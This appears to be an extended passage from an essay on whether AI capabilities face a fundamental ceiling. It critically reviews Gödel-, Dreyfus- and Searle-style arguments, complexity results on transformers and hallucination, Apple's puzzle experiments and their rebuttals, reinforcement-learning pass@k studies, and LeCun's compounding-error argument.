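Buono (2026) takes that second option for granted in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a draft from September 2026. He applies incompleteness to AI and agrees that humans, being finite, have the same limit. The draft calls for some caution. Buono is an independent researcher, and he writes that a computer can always decide whether a system can derive a given statement, which Church and Turing disproved in the 1930s for systems this strong. He also doubts that his theorem applies directly to a language model on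 its own. But he remarks that each retrained version of a system has its own unprovable statement, and this follows from Gödel's original theorem wherever that theorem applies.

For that reason, incompleteness can't mark the level AI has reached today. A simple arithmetic program from 1961 and a machine from 2100 would each have a statement it couldn't prove, however different their abilities. Results about how much a language model can compute in a single run are more specific, and Gödel's theorem doesn't imply them. Lucas never claimed that incompleteness kept machines at a low level. He expected them to outdo people at many things, and called the question they can't answer "rather niggling, even trivial". He also allowed that a sufficiently complex artefact might turn out to have a mind, though he would then have stopped calling it a machine. The strict ceiling claim covers such an artefact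 even if it isn't called a machine.

### Dreyfus on skill and rules

Hubert Dreyfus was more interested in everyday skill than in mathematics, where explicit rules work unusually well. According to Brey (2001), he was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s when his students told him that the computer had made his theories of knowledge obsolete. He discussed computers with his brother Stuart, a computer specialist, and concluded that the students were wrong.

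Researchers at that time wrote programs that represented facts as symbols and manipulated them according to rules. Dreyfus held that skilled people don't work like this. An experienced driver slows down because the situation looks dangerous, usually without consulting any rule. A programmer could write a rule about keeping a safe distance, but it would need exceptions for ice or an erratic driver ahead, and further rules about when each exception applied. Since the need for further rules never ends, Dreyfus concluded that explicit rules can't capture ordinary skill and that programs consisting of them would fail at it.

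Hubert Dreyfus was largely right about the AI research of 1957 to 1967, including work on translation and problem solving. He examines it in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of a book first published in 1972. The book's seller, Penguin Random House, credits him with predicting that the grand plans for general problem solvers and translation machines would fail. AI researchers ridiculed him at first, but some of his ideas came back into favour in the 1980s, according to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. In 2007 he said of his opponents, "I figure I won and it's over".

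But a neural network isn't the kind of program Dreyfus was attacking. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves wrote that such a network learns to turn situations into actions without anyone giving it rules from a theory of the subject. A computer running the network does follow rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for driving or translating, so the endless exceptions never arise in the form Dreyfus described. Translation software now works well enough for millions of people to rely on it, mostly because developers replaced handwritten rules with training.

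Dreyfus's argument therefore does imply a limit on capability, but only for one method, which researchers have largely moved on from. It is a good precedent for arguing today that language models are a method with a limit, but not for arguing that AI as a whole has stopped improving, because the field went on to improve by other means.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher Searle (1980) argued against a different view, which he called strong AI. It holds that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about simple stories. If a man in a story is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, the program can work out that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't mention this.

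Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but he has batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English that tells him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in. He identifies them purely by shape. The incoming symbols are questions about a story, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word. The argument behind the example is:

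1. A program is a set of rules for manipulating symbols by their form.
2. Understanding requires the symbols to mean something to whoever or whatever uses them.
3. Someone can follow any such rules without knowing what the symbols mean, as the man in the room does.
4. So running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rulebook and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this doesn't settle the matter, because something can be true of a process going on inside a person without being true of the person. Searle says his critics' only reason to believe that such a process understands Chinese is that its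 answers are good. The disagreement will probably continue, because people differ on whether good answers are persuasive evidence of understanding.

The question of a ceiling doesn't depend on which of them is right. Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. He writes that a system could respond to Chinese exactly as a native speaker would and still understand nothing, and he makes the same point about his adding machine, which calculates without understanding numbers. His argument would still work if the room gave better answers than any human could, so it can't show that a computer's performance must stop at any level, let alone that of 2026.

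People sometimes add a premise to the Chinese room argument, that a system without understanding must fail when it meets something unfamiliar. That would limit capability, but it is a prediction about behaviour and needs behavioural evidence. The thought experiment can't provide any, because it assumes that the man never gives a wrong answer.

### The argument from the human brain

Searle's answer to whether a machine could think was "obviously, yes. We are precisely such machines." This remark contains the main argument against the claim that machines must stay below humans. The human brain is a physical system that achieves general intelligence. If one physical system can do something, people could in principle build another that does it. So people could in principle build a machine with general intelligence.

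Natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model of them, and AI developers don't design a network's abilities from a theory either. This counts against the claim that machines must always stay below humans, including Landgrebe and Smith's version, which relies on the limits of mathematical modelling.

The argument is much weaker as a forecast. It leaves open whether a digital computer would be the right kind of machine, how much the machine would cost, and whether anyone would succeed. It also applies only to tasks where people are still ahead, as they were on Stanford's clock-reading test. Where AI already outperforms everyone, the brain is no evidence that a machine could go further.

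A dualist, who believes that the mind is not physical, rejects the first step. Turing discussed a religious version of this view, which holds that only humans have the immortal souls that thinking requires. He replied that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant with a suitably improved brain, and so presumably to a machine. Dualism by itself doesn't rule out intelligent machines. It also leaves open what the soul contributes. If the soul contributes only conscious experience, a machine without a soul could still do everything a person does. If it contributes some ability, the dualist has to specify which one, and developers can then try to build a machine with that ability.

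Penrose thinks the brain is physical, so he isn't a dualist in this sense, but he also thinks it relies on processes that no computer can calculate. If he's right, computers will always fall short of human understanding in some way, but a machine that used the same physical processes might not.

Defenders of embodied cognition accept that humans are physical but object to the emphasis on the brain. In their view, intelligence belongs to a whole creature that has needs and acts in the world, and a brain that had never been part of one would achieve very little. Dreyfus held a similar view. The bookseller The Nile's listing for *What Computers Still Can't Do* describes the original book as a manifesto on the "inherent inability of disembodied machines to mimic higher mental functions". That now looks too strong, given how well systems without bodies do at olympiad mathematics. The view is more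 plausible for practical skills such as nursing or repairing a boiler, where text may leave out much of what people learn on the job. Even there, the obvious response is to put the AI in a robot and let it practise.

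## Do mathematical results about language models show that they have reached a limit?

Unlike Gödel's theorem, several recent proofs are specifically about transformers or the way developers train them. Many of these proofs start from the fact that a transformer does only a limited amount of calculation each time it runs.

### What one run of the network can do

Engineers call one run of the network a forward pass. The network turns each piece of text in the prompt into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed number of layers, which is the same for hard and easy questions. Each layer updates every list by doing arithmetic on it and on the lists for earlier pieces of text. After the last layer, the network produces one new piece of text.

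A longer prompt gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the forward pass to a circuit that gets wider, but not deeper, as the input grows. In a network with L layers, information can move at most L steps. This seriously restricts calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before.

Computer scientists use the name TC⁰ for the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the network stores its numbers with limited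 precision, as real networks do.

### Following five cups

Suppose five cups marked A to E stand in a row, and someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, 3 and 4, 2 and 5, and finally 1 and 3. A model that writes out its steps can record the row after each swap:

| Swap | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
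| 1 and 5 | E C A D B |
| 3 and 4 | E C D A B |
| 2 and 5 | E B D A C |
| 1 and 3 | D B E A C |

Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so one forward pass can easily produce it. A thousand swaps would take a thousand lines, none harder than the first.

A model that has to answer immediately must process the whole list of swaps in one pass through its layers. With two cups there is a shortcut, because the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which a shallow circuit can compute. Nobody knows a shortcut for five cups. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is as hard as any other task in a large family of tracking problems, so a shortcut for it would give shortcuts for all of them. Most experts think no such shortcut exists, but they haven't proved it.

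The best known approach is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Six swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten, and a million take twenty. A network with many layers could therefore, in principle, handle a list far longer than anyone would type. If the experts' guess is right, the theorem implies that a given network fails at some length, but it doesn't give that length.

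In practice, small networks fail early when they don't write out their steps. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. The networks solved the task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers. Experiments by He and colleagues gave a similar result on related puzzles of 8 to 128 steps, and accuracy fell to chance when they erased the written steps just before the answer.

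In a similar test on larger reasoning models, erasing the chain of thought lowered scores on mathematics tests by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Part of that drop may have come from interrupting the models in a way their training hadn't prepared them for. But such a large effect would be surprising if the written steps did not help the models reach their answers.

### "Hallucination Stations"

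A much stronger conclusion about the limited forward pass comes from Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*. A hallucination is a false or made-up answer that a model presents as fact, though they also count answers that are right by accident. Their argument goes like this:

1. If a prompt has N pieces and the network represents each as a list of d numbers, processing it takes roughly N²·d operations, because the network compares every piece with every other.
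2. Some tasks require more operations than that. A 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns guarantees that there are infinitely many.
3. Nothing can complete a task in fewer steps than the task requires.
4. So a language model, or an agent built on one, must hallucinate when it gets such a task. For the same reason, it can't reliably check another agent's work.

The third step is obviously true and the second is a theorem, but the problem is in the first. N²·d is the computation needed to produce one piece of text. A model that writes 10,000 pieces repeats that computation about 10,000 times, although in practice it reuses some of the work. The total has no fixed limit unless something limits the length of the answer.

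The formula isn't a practical threshold either. Sikka and Sikka counted about 109 billion operations when a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, ran on a prompt of 17 tokens. The model represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers, so N²·d is only about 890,000. The formula describes how computation grows when prompts are very long, and it leaves out most of the computation on short ones.

Some of the paper's examples also don't work. One is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers), which takes about n³ operations by the usual method. But a prompt that lists both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so the paper's own bound of N² allows the model at least 4n⁴ operations, which is always more than n³. Another example is counting the possible strings of a given length, which the paper treats as being as hard as listing them all. But counting the strings of length 20 that two symbols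 can form only requires calculating 2²⁰, which is 1,048,576.

In their travelling salesperson example, the task is to verify that a proposed route through 20 cities is the shortest. They estimate that this means checking about 10¹⁷ routes, which is right if one checks each route separately. But a method that Held and Karp published in 1962 reuses the results for partial routes and gives the exact answer in roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. A model that can write and run programs could use this method.

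### Do written steps get around the limit?

Sikka and Sikka consider whether reasoning models avoid the limits in their argument. They write that "intuitively we don't believe they do" and promise a more rigorous analysis later. Their two reasons are that each step of a reasoning model still performs the same limited amount of computation, and that companies allow far fewer steps than many tasks need. They also cite Apple's experiments, in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of puzzles.

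The first reason fails, because many small steps can add up to a large calculation, as they do when a person does long division. Merrill and Sabharwal prove a precise version of this. If n is the length of the input and t(n) is the number of written steps, then

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)).

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The right side is the set that some transformer can solve with about t(n) written steps. So if a Turing machine can solve a problem in n³ steps, some transformer can solve it in about n³ written steps.

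How much the steps help depends on how many there are. If the number grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about ten steps for an input of 1,000 pieces), the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, as in the cup example, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which computer scientists usually treat as the problems a computer can feasibly solve.

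The proof uses an idealised transformer that differs slightly from commercial ones. It also shows only that suitable internal numbers exist, not that training would find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asking when a transformer that learns from short chains of thought will handle longer ones correctly. Under a standard idealised account of learning, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking position, they can guarantee this only for problems in TC⁰, which need no chain of thought.

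Kraus and colleagues also found that the guarantee extends to anything a Turing machine can do if every position gets its own label and the model records each change instead of copying everything out again. For the cups, this would mean numbering the swaps and noting only which two cups moved. In their experiments, these techniques helped small transformers solve problems longer than those in their training and improved the answers of three older open models. The limit therefore depends partly on how a model writes down its work, which developers can change.

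Sikka and Sikka's second reason, the budget, is more convincing. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large transformer for that many steps is probably impractical. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, and having a language model write them all out would cost too much. But the model can write a program of a few lines that an ordinary computer can run in about a second. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model. Agents usually have tools, so the paper's conclusion about agents doesn't follow.

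*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a Hong Kong doctoral thesis, also recommends handing work to tools beyond a certain depth of reasoning. Guo claims that a model's accuracy collapses past that depth, which Guo puts at 19 to 31 steps for twelve network designs, and that extra training makes almost no difference. But Guo calculates the depth from the network's width and number of layers, so a different network could have a higher limit. The thesis reports that systems with tools beat older reasoning models on a software test at about a third of the cost. A few other proofs are about truth and learning, where extra steps don't help in the same way. How much these proofs matter depends on whether they cover typical questions or only the worst cases, whether they still hold when an approximate answer is good enough, whether tools get around them, and whether people have the same limit.

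### Must a language model give false answers?

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists five limits on language models: they hallucinate, make poor use of long inputs, match patterns where they should reason, get distracted by the documents they look up, and connect images badly with words. The strongest proofs concern hallucination. The other four limits are mostly weaknesses of current designs, and the paper suggests ways to reduce them.

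The first proof is a diagonal argument, which Cantor invented to compare infinite sets. It starts with two numbered lists, one of every possible language model and one of every possible question. It then defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

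This argument is valid, but the truth in it is constructed only to contradict the models, and nobody needs to ask those questions. The list also includes every future model, however good, and it could include a person too, if their answers follow some procedure that a computer could in principle carry out.

A second theorem strengthens this to infinitely many errors per model. The printed proof has a mistake. It selects the model to contradict by computing k mod (k+1), which always equals k, so it again gives only one error per model. This is easy to fix by going through the models in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that each one comes up infinitely often.

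But a model can make infinitely many errors and still rarely be wrong. A model that was wrong only on questions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make just seven errors in the first million questions. The theorem covers the worst cases and doesn't establish how often a typical user gets a false answer.

The third theorem uses a more natural problem. In 1936 Turing showed that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any model answering yes or no to all such questions gets infinitely many wrong. Giving the model a calculator or search engine doesn't remove this limit, because it applies to every computer. It probably applies to people as well, unless Penrose is right that human thinking goes beyond computation. However, a model can avoid a false answer by saying that it doesn't know. Mohsin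 and colleagues reply that refusing leaves the model incomplete, which is true, but leaving a question unanswered is much better than answering it wrongly.

The paper's fourth theorem applies to ordinary facts. If a set of facts has no pattern, as with people's birthdays, learning one doesn't help with the next, and the training data a model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. The paper cites a finding that GPT-4 was right more than 90% of the time about very well-known people but less than 40% about people whom hardly anyone looks up.

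Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give what I think is best described as the statistical version of this argument.

 

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how often a model should make factual errors after pretraining. Roughly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. This estimate concerns typical questions, so it matters more in practice than the diagonal argument. It applies to a model answering from memory, and a model can avoid these errors by looking up the birthday. People also need to look up a stranger's birthday, because they can't work it out by reasoning.

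Kalai and colleagues don't conclude that hallucinations are inevitable, because a system that answered only from a fixed list of known facts, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. They blame benchmarks for much of the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none. Mohsin and colleagues name several major benchmarks that score answers this way.

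Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. Developers could adopt such a rule now, so this part of the problem is not a limit on AI.

### Do prompts contain enough information?

A model can also fail because the user hasn't told it enough. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) proves that when prompts carry too little information to tell different tasks apart, some average error remains however good the model is.

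Suppose a user might want any one of K equally likely tasks, and at most B bits of information about which one reach the part of the system that solves it. The average loss is then at least

αδ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K),

or zero if that is negative. Here α is the share of all requests that come from this group of tasks. The quantity δ measures how different the tasks are, as the smallest average loss from giving one response to two of them. With 1,024 tasks and 4 bits of information, the expression in brackets is 1 − 5/10, so the loss is at least half of αδ. With 9 bits or more, the bound falls to zero.

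The theorem assumes that no response suits more than one of the tasks well. This is often false for everyday requests, where one decent answer may serve many slightly different purposes.

Mguni and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports pain on a scale from 1 to 10. If the true severity runs from 0 to 1, patients at 0.41 and 0.49 both report a 5. The best estimate for both is 0.45, which is slightly wrong for each. A human doctor given only the number would make the same error. This theorem is stronger than the diagonal argument in that it covers typical cases and approximate answers. But it limits how much the message can convey, not the intelligence of whoever receives it, and a doctor or a chatbot can ask another question. Mguni and colleagues themselves suggest that images and external memory could help.

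### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

The most ambitious proof is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues. They imagine an engineer who has unlimited access to examples of human behaviour and can use any learning method. She must find a program of limited size that behaves as a human might, and the program only has to do noticeably better than chance. They prove that if a practical method could always find such a program, it could also solve a large family of problems, called NP-hard, that most computer scientists believe no practical method can solve.

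The theorem requires only that the program beat chance, so critics can't dismiss it as a demand for perfection. The proof also allows the engineer any practical method, so better tools wouldn't get around it. The theorem doesn't apply to people in the same way, because it concerns how hard it is to build a mind from examples of behaviour, and human minds weren't built that way.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof shows that no practical method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviours, including patterns constructed to be as confusing as possible. But the engineer has to learn only the human pattern, which may be far more regular. Repairing the proof would require defining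 "human-like" precisely, showing that human behaviour is among the hard cases, and considering that real learning systems favour some patterns, which may be the ones that matter.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the proof as it stands. Language models already predict what people will write much better than chance, which would be surprising if human behaviour were as hard to learn as the worst possible pattern. His reply leaves the question of whether anyone will build human-level AI by learning from data as open as it was before the proof.

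### From "a limit exists" to "AI has reached it"

In sorting, programmers do know that they are close to a limit. A program that sorts 1,000 items by comparing two at a time needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, because each comparison can at best halve the number of orders that remain possible. A common method called merge sort never needs more than 8,977, so no other method that compares pairs can improve on its worst case by more than about 5%.

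To show that language models have reached a limit, one needs to know the best possible performance on a task and how well the current method does on it. The theorems about AI don't establish the best possible performance for any broad range of work. The result about forward passes doesn't give the length at which a particular network fails, and the diagonal argument gives no error rate. The bound on prompts depends on quantities that nobody seems to have measured for ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues come closest, but their figure covers only one kind of fact and a model that can't look anything up.

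Even the limit on sorting applies only to programs that compare pairs. A program can sort three-digit numbers without comparing any two of them, by putting them into piles by their last digit, then their middle digit, then their first. Similarly, writing out steps and using tools let a language model do things that it cannot do in a single forward pass.

The theorems also held while AI was improving. The limit on a forward pass applied to the first transformers in 2017 and to all the better ones since. Even immediate answers, where that limit applies in full, improved years sooner than researchers had predicted, so single forward passes can't have been at their limit when those researchers made their forecast.

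## Do experiments show that current models cannot reason or generalise further?

Researchers can make a problem gradually harder to look for the point at which a real model fails, which theorems don't give. The best-known attempt is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles got large enough, and the researchers suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

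### Apple's puzzles

Most of the argument afterwards was about the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a single row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

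Shojaee and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of thought. They also compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same network, and tested OpenAI's o3-mini for accuracy. Each model got 25 attempts at each size, and a program checked every move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

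On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better at medium sizes, and both kinds failed completely at large sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the failures began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help.

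Puzzles with longer solutions also weren't always harder for the models. Claude made about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed a three-pair River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has fewer examples of River Crossing, so the models had less to learn from. If so, the models depend on familiar solutions more than their scores on mathematics tests suggest.

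### Were the tests fair?

Lawsen (2025) replied within the month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The clearest objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and the models got zero for failing to solve them. Apple's team used a three-person boat for the larger puzzles, and with that boat no solution exists for six or more pairs.

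Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of output tokens or stopped early to avoid running out. At ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks exceeds the 64,000-token limit, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the solution, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks, a puzzle that takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

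Apple's researchers revised the study, dropping Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models had already failed River Crossing at three pairs. They also had a good answer to the objection that models failed because they ran out of tokens. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for the token limit to be the cause. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before that limit.

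A replication supports both sides in part. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so it didn't have to write a long solution at once. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it handled 100 pairs with a four-place boat. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-place boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

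Apple found a real weakness, since the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps in text. It is much less clear that they couldn't reason, because some could write a correct general solution as a program. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would be like letting a student use software in an integration exam, when the teacher wants to know what the student understands. Excluding tools is a reasonable way to test a network by itself, but the strict ceiling claim is about whole systems, and a system that writes and runs the program has solved the puzzle.

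The suddenness of the collapse is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model that reasons should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse abruptly. But the paper also gives a formula that undermines this hypothesis. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves the whole puzzle with probability p raised to the number of moves, and each extra disk roughly doubles that number. A careful person who slipped on one move in a thousand would show the same sudden collapse, succeeding 77% of the time with 8 disks, 36% with 10, and under 2% with 12.

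### Later tests on puzzles

Utsho and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. These models lasted longer than older ones before they too collapsed. Some caution is warranted because the paper lists sizes for several closed models whose developers don't publish them. Still, the general result is plausible, and it is consistent with both a persistent weakness and steady improvement.

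The weakness depends heavily on how the work is organised. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system gives each move to a fresh run of a language model, takes several votes on it, and discards answers that look suspicious. To have a 50% chance of making that many moves without a mistake, a system must average no more than about one uncorrected error per 1.5 million moves.

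Voting works on Hanoi because models rarely make errors at any step. It often fails on Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method for that puzzle but no tools. The models were almost perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones, and asking again mostly produced the same mistake. Different models got stuck in different places, so the difficulty was not in the puzzle itself.

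Pushkin and Abbé then had the models look eight moves ahead and compared the predictions from overlapping attempts. This way, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. It had solved none of them one isolated move at a time, even with voting. In Apple's tests, models' accuracy had collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. GPT-5.2 was running at a low reasoning setting, so it could probably have done better.

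Models have also improved at puzzles that require finding a solution, not just carrying one out. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) has 300 logic puzzles of the kind people solve on paper. Models released before late 2024 solved almost none of them, and o3 solved 3%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27.3% with its chain of thought turned on, but only one puzzle with it turned off.

*Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) reports a quicker change on very hard Sudoku puzzles. The leading language models of April 2026 solved none, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54%. It solved only 26% of a set of difficult mazes. Davis and colleagues also built a small transformer, with 800,000 internal numbers compared with billions in large language models, and it solved 99.999% of 422,786 Sudoku puzzles. It runs its four layers 16 times to narrow down the possible digits in each square.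 When it ran the layers only once, accuracy dropped to 48%.

That small network can only solve the puzzle it was trained on, but it proves that machines can score above 54% at Sudoku and that the transformer architecture can do far better than today's general models.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

Another experiment tests where reasoning models get their abilities. Developers produce these models largely through reinforcement learning, the kind of post-training that rewards successful attempts at problems. If this training only brings out abilities a model already had after pretraining, companies will reach its limit once they have brought out all of them.

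Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many tries. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model, which has had no reinforcement learning, has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems per attempt. After reinforcement learning, the chance is 90% on one and zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2% on average and the trained model 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

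Yue and colleagues repeatedly found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model of the Qwen family was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems in one set. It had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was valid. The results were similar for programming, where guessing would almost never pass a full set of software tests. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could have written them itself.

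Several later studies disagree about what this means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, a model became able to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had failed 256 times in a row. The total number of problems it could solve still fell, because training continued for too long on problems it could already solve and it lost the ability to solve others. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

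The first result is weaker than it sounds, because a model can fail 256 times on a problem it is able to solve. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and it might then succeed in a second round without any training. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the rise in pass@256 on whole benchmarks.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) probably gives the best explanation of why both sides have evidence. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will get all 30 right about twice in ten million attempts, so nobody is likely to see it succeed. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem about one time in five. The base model could already do each step, but for practical purposes solving the whole problem is a new ability.

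The dispute continues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) is closer to Yue's side, and finds that the training changes which answers a model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. On the other side, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum because a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, since it has no success to reinforce. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a rough consensus that the training mostly sharpens what a model can already do, but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

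Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result doesn't support a ceiling on AI. Users normally want one answer, not 256 with no indication of which is correct, so a rise from 26% to 42% on the first attempt is a gain in capability. In their comparison of six training methods, the trained models still scored over 40 points lower on their first attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts, so first attempts could improve a lot more without exceeding the base model's limit. They also found that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's reasoning, did extend what it could solve. A better base model would also raise the limit for any model built on it.

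They tested fairly small open models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result. They attribute the problem to current methods and expect better ones.

### LeCun's argument from accumulating errors

Yann LeCun has a more general reason to doubt that language models can do long pieces of work. Each piece of text a model writes might be the one that takes the answer off course. If the chance of an error is e at each step, and no error is ever repaired, the chance of getting through n steps is

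(1 − e)ⁿ.

The expression (1 − e)^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small e is, and LeCun concluded from this that the design has to change. A model has even odds when the expression equals one half, which happens at a length of n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e).

| Error rate per step | Steps at even odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 138 |
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 |

The algebra is right, but the table also gives good reason for optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in accuracy have large effects once accuracy is high. When a model improves from 99% to 99.9% per step, it gains less than one point on a test of single steps, and most people would say it had levelled off, but it can now do tasks ten times as long. Someone who judges AI by short questions could therefore see a plateau while the length of tasks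 it can finish is growing quickly.

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without a chain of thought, even the best of the Qwen and Gemma models tested fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

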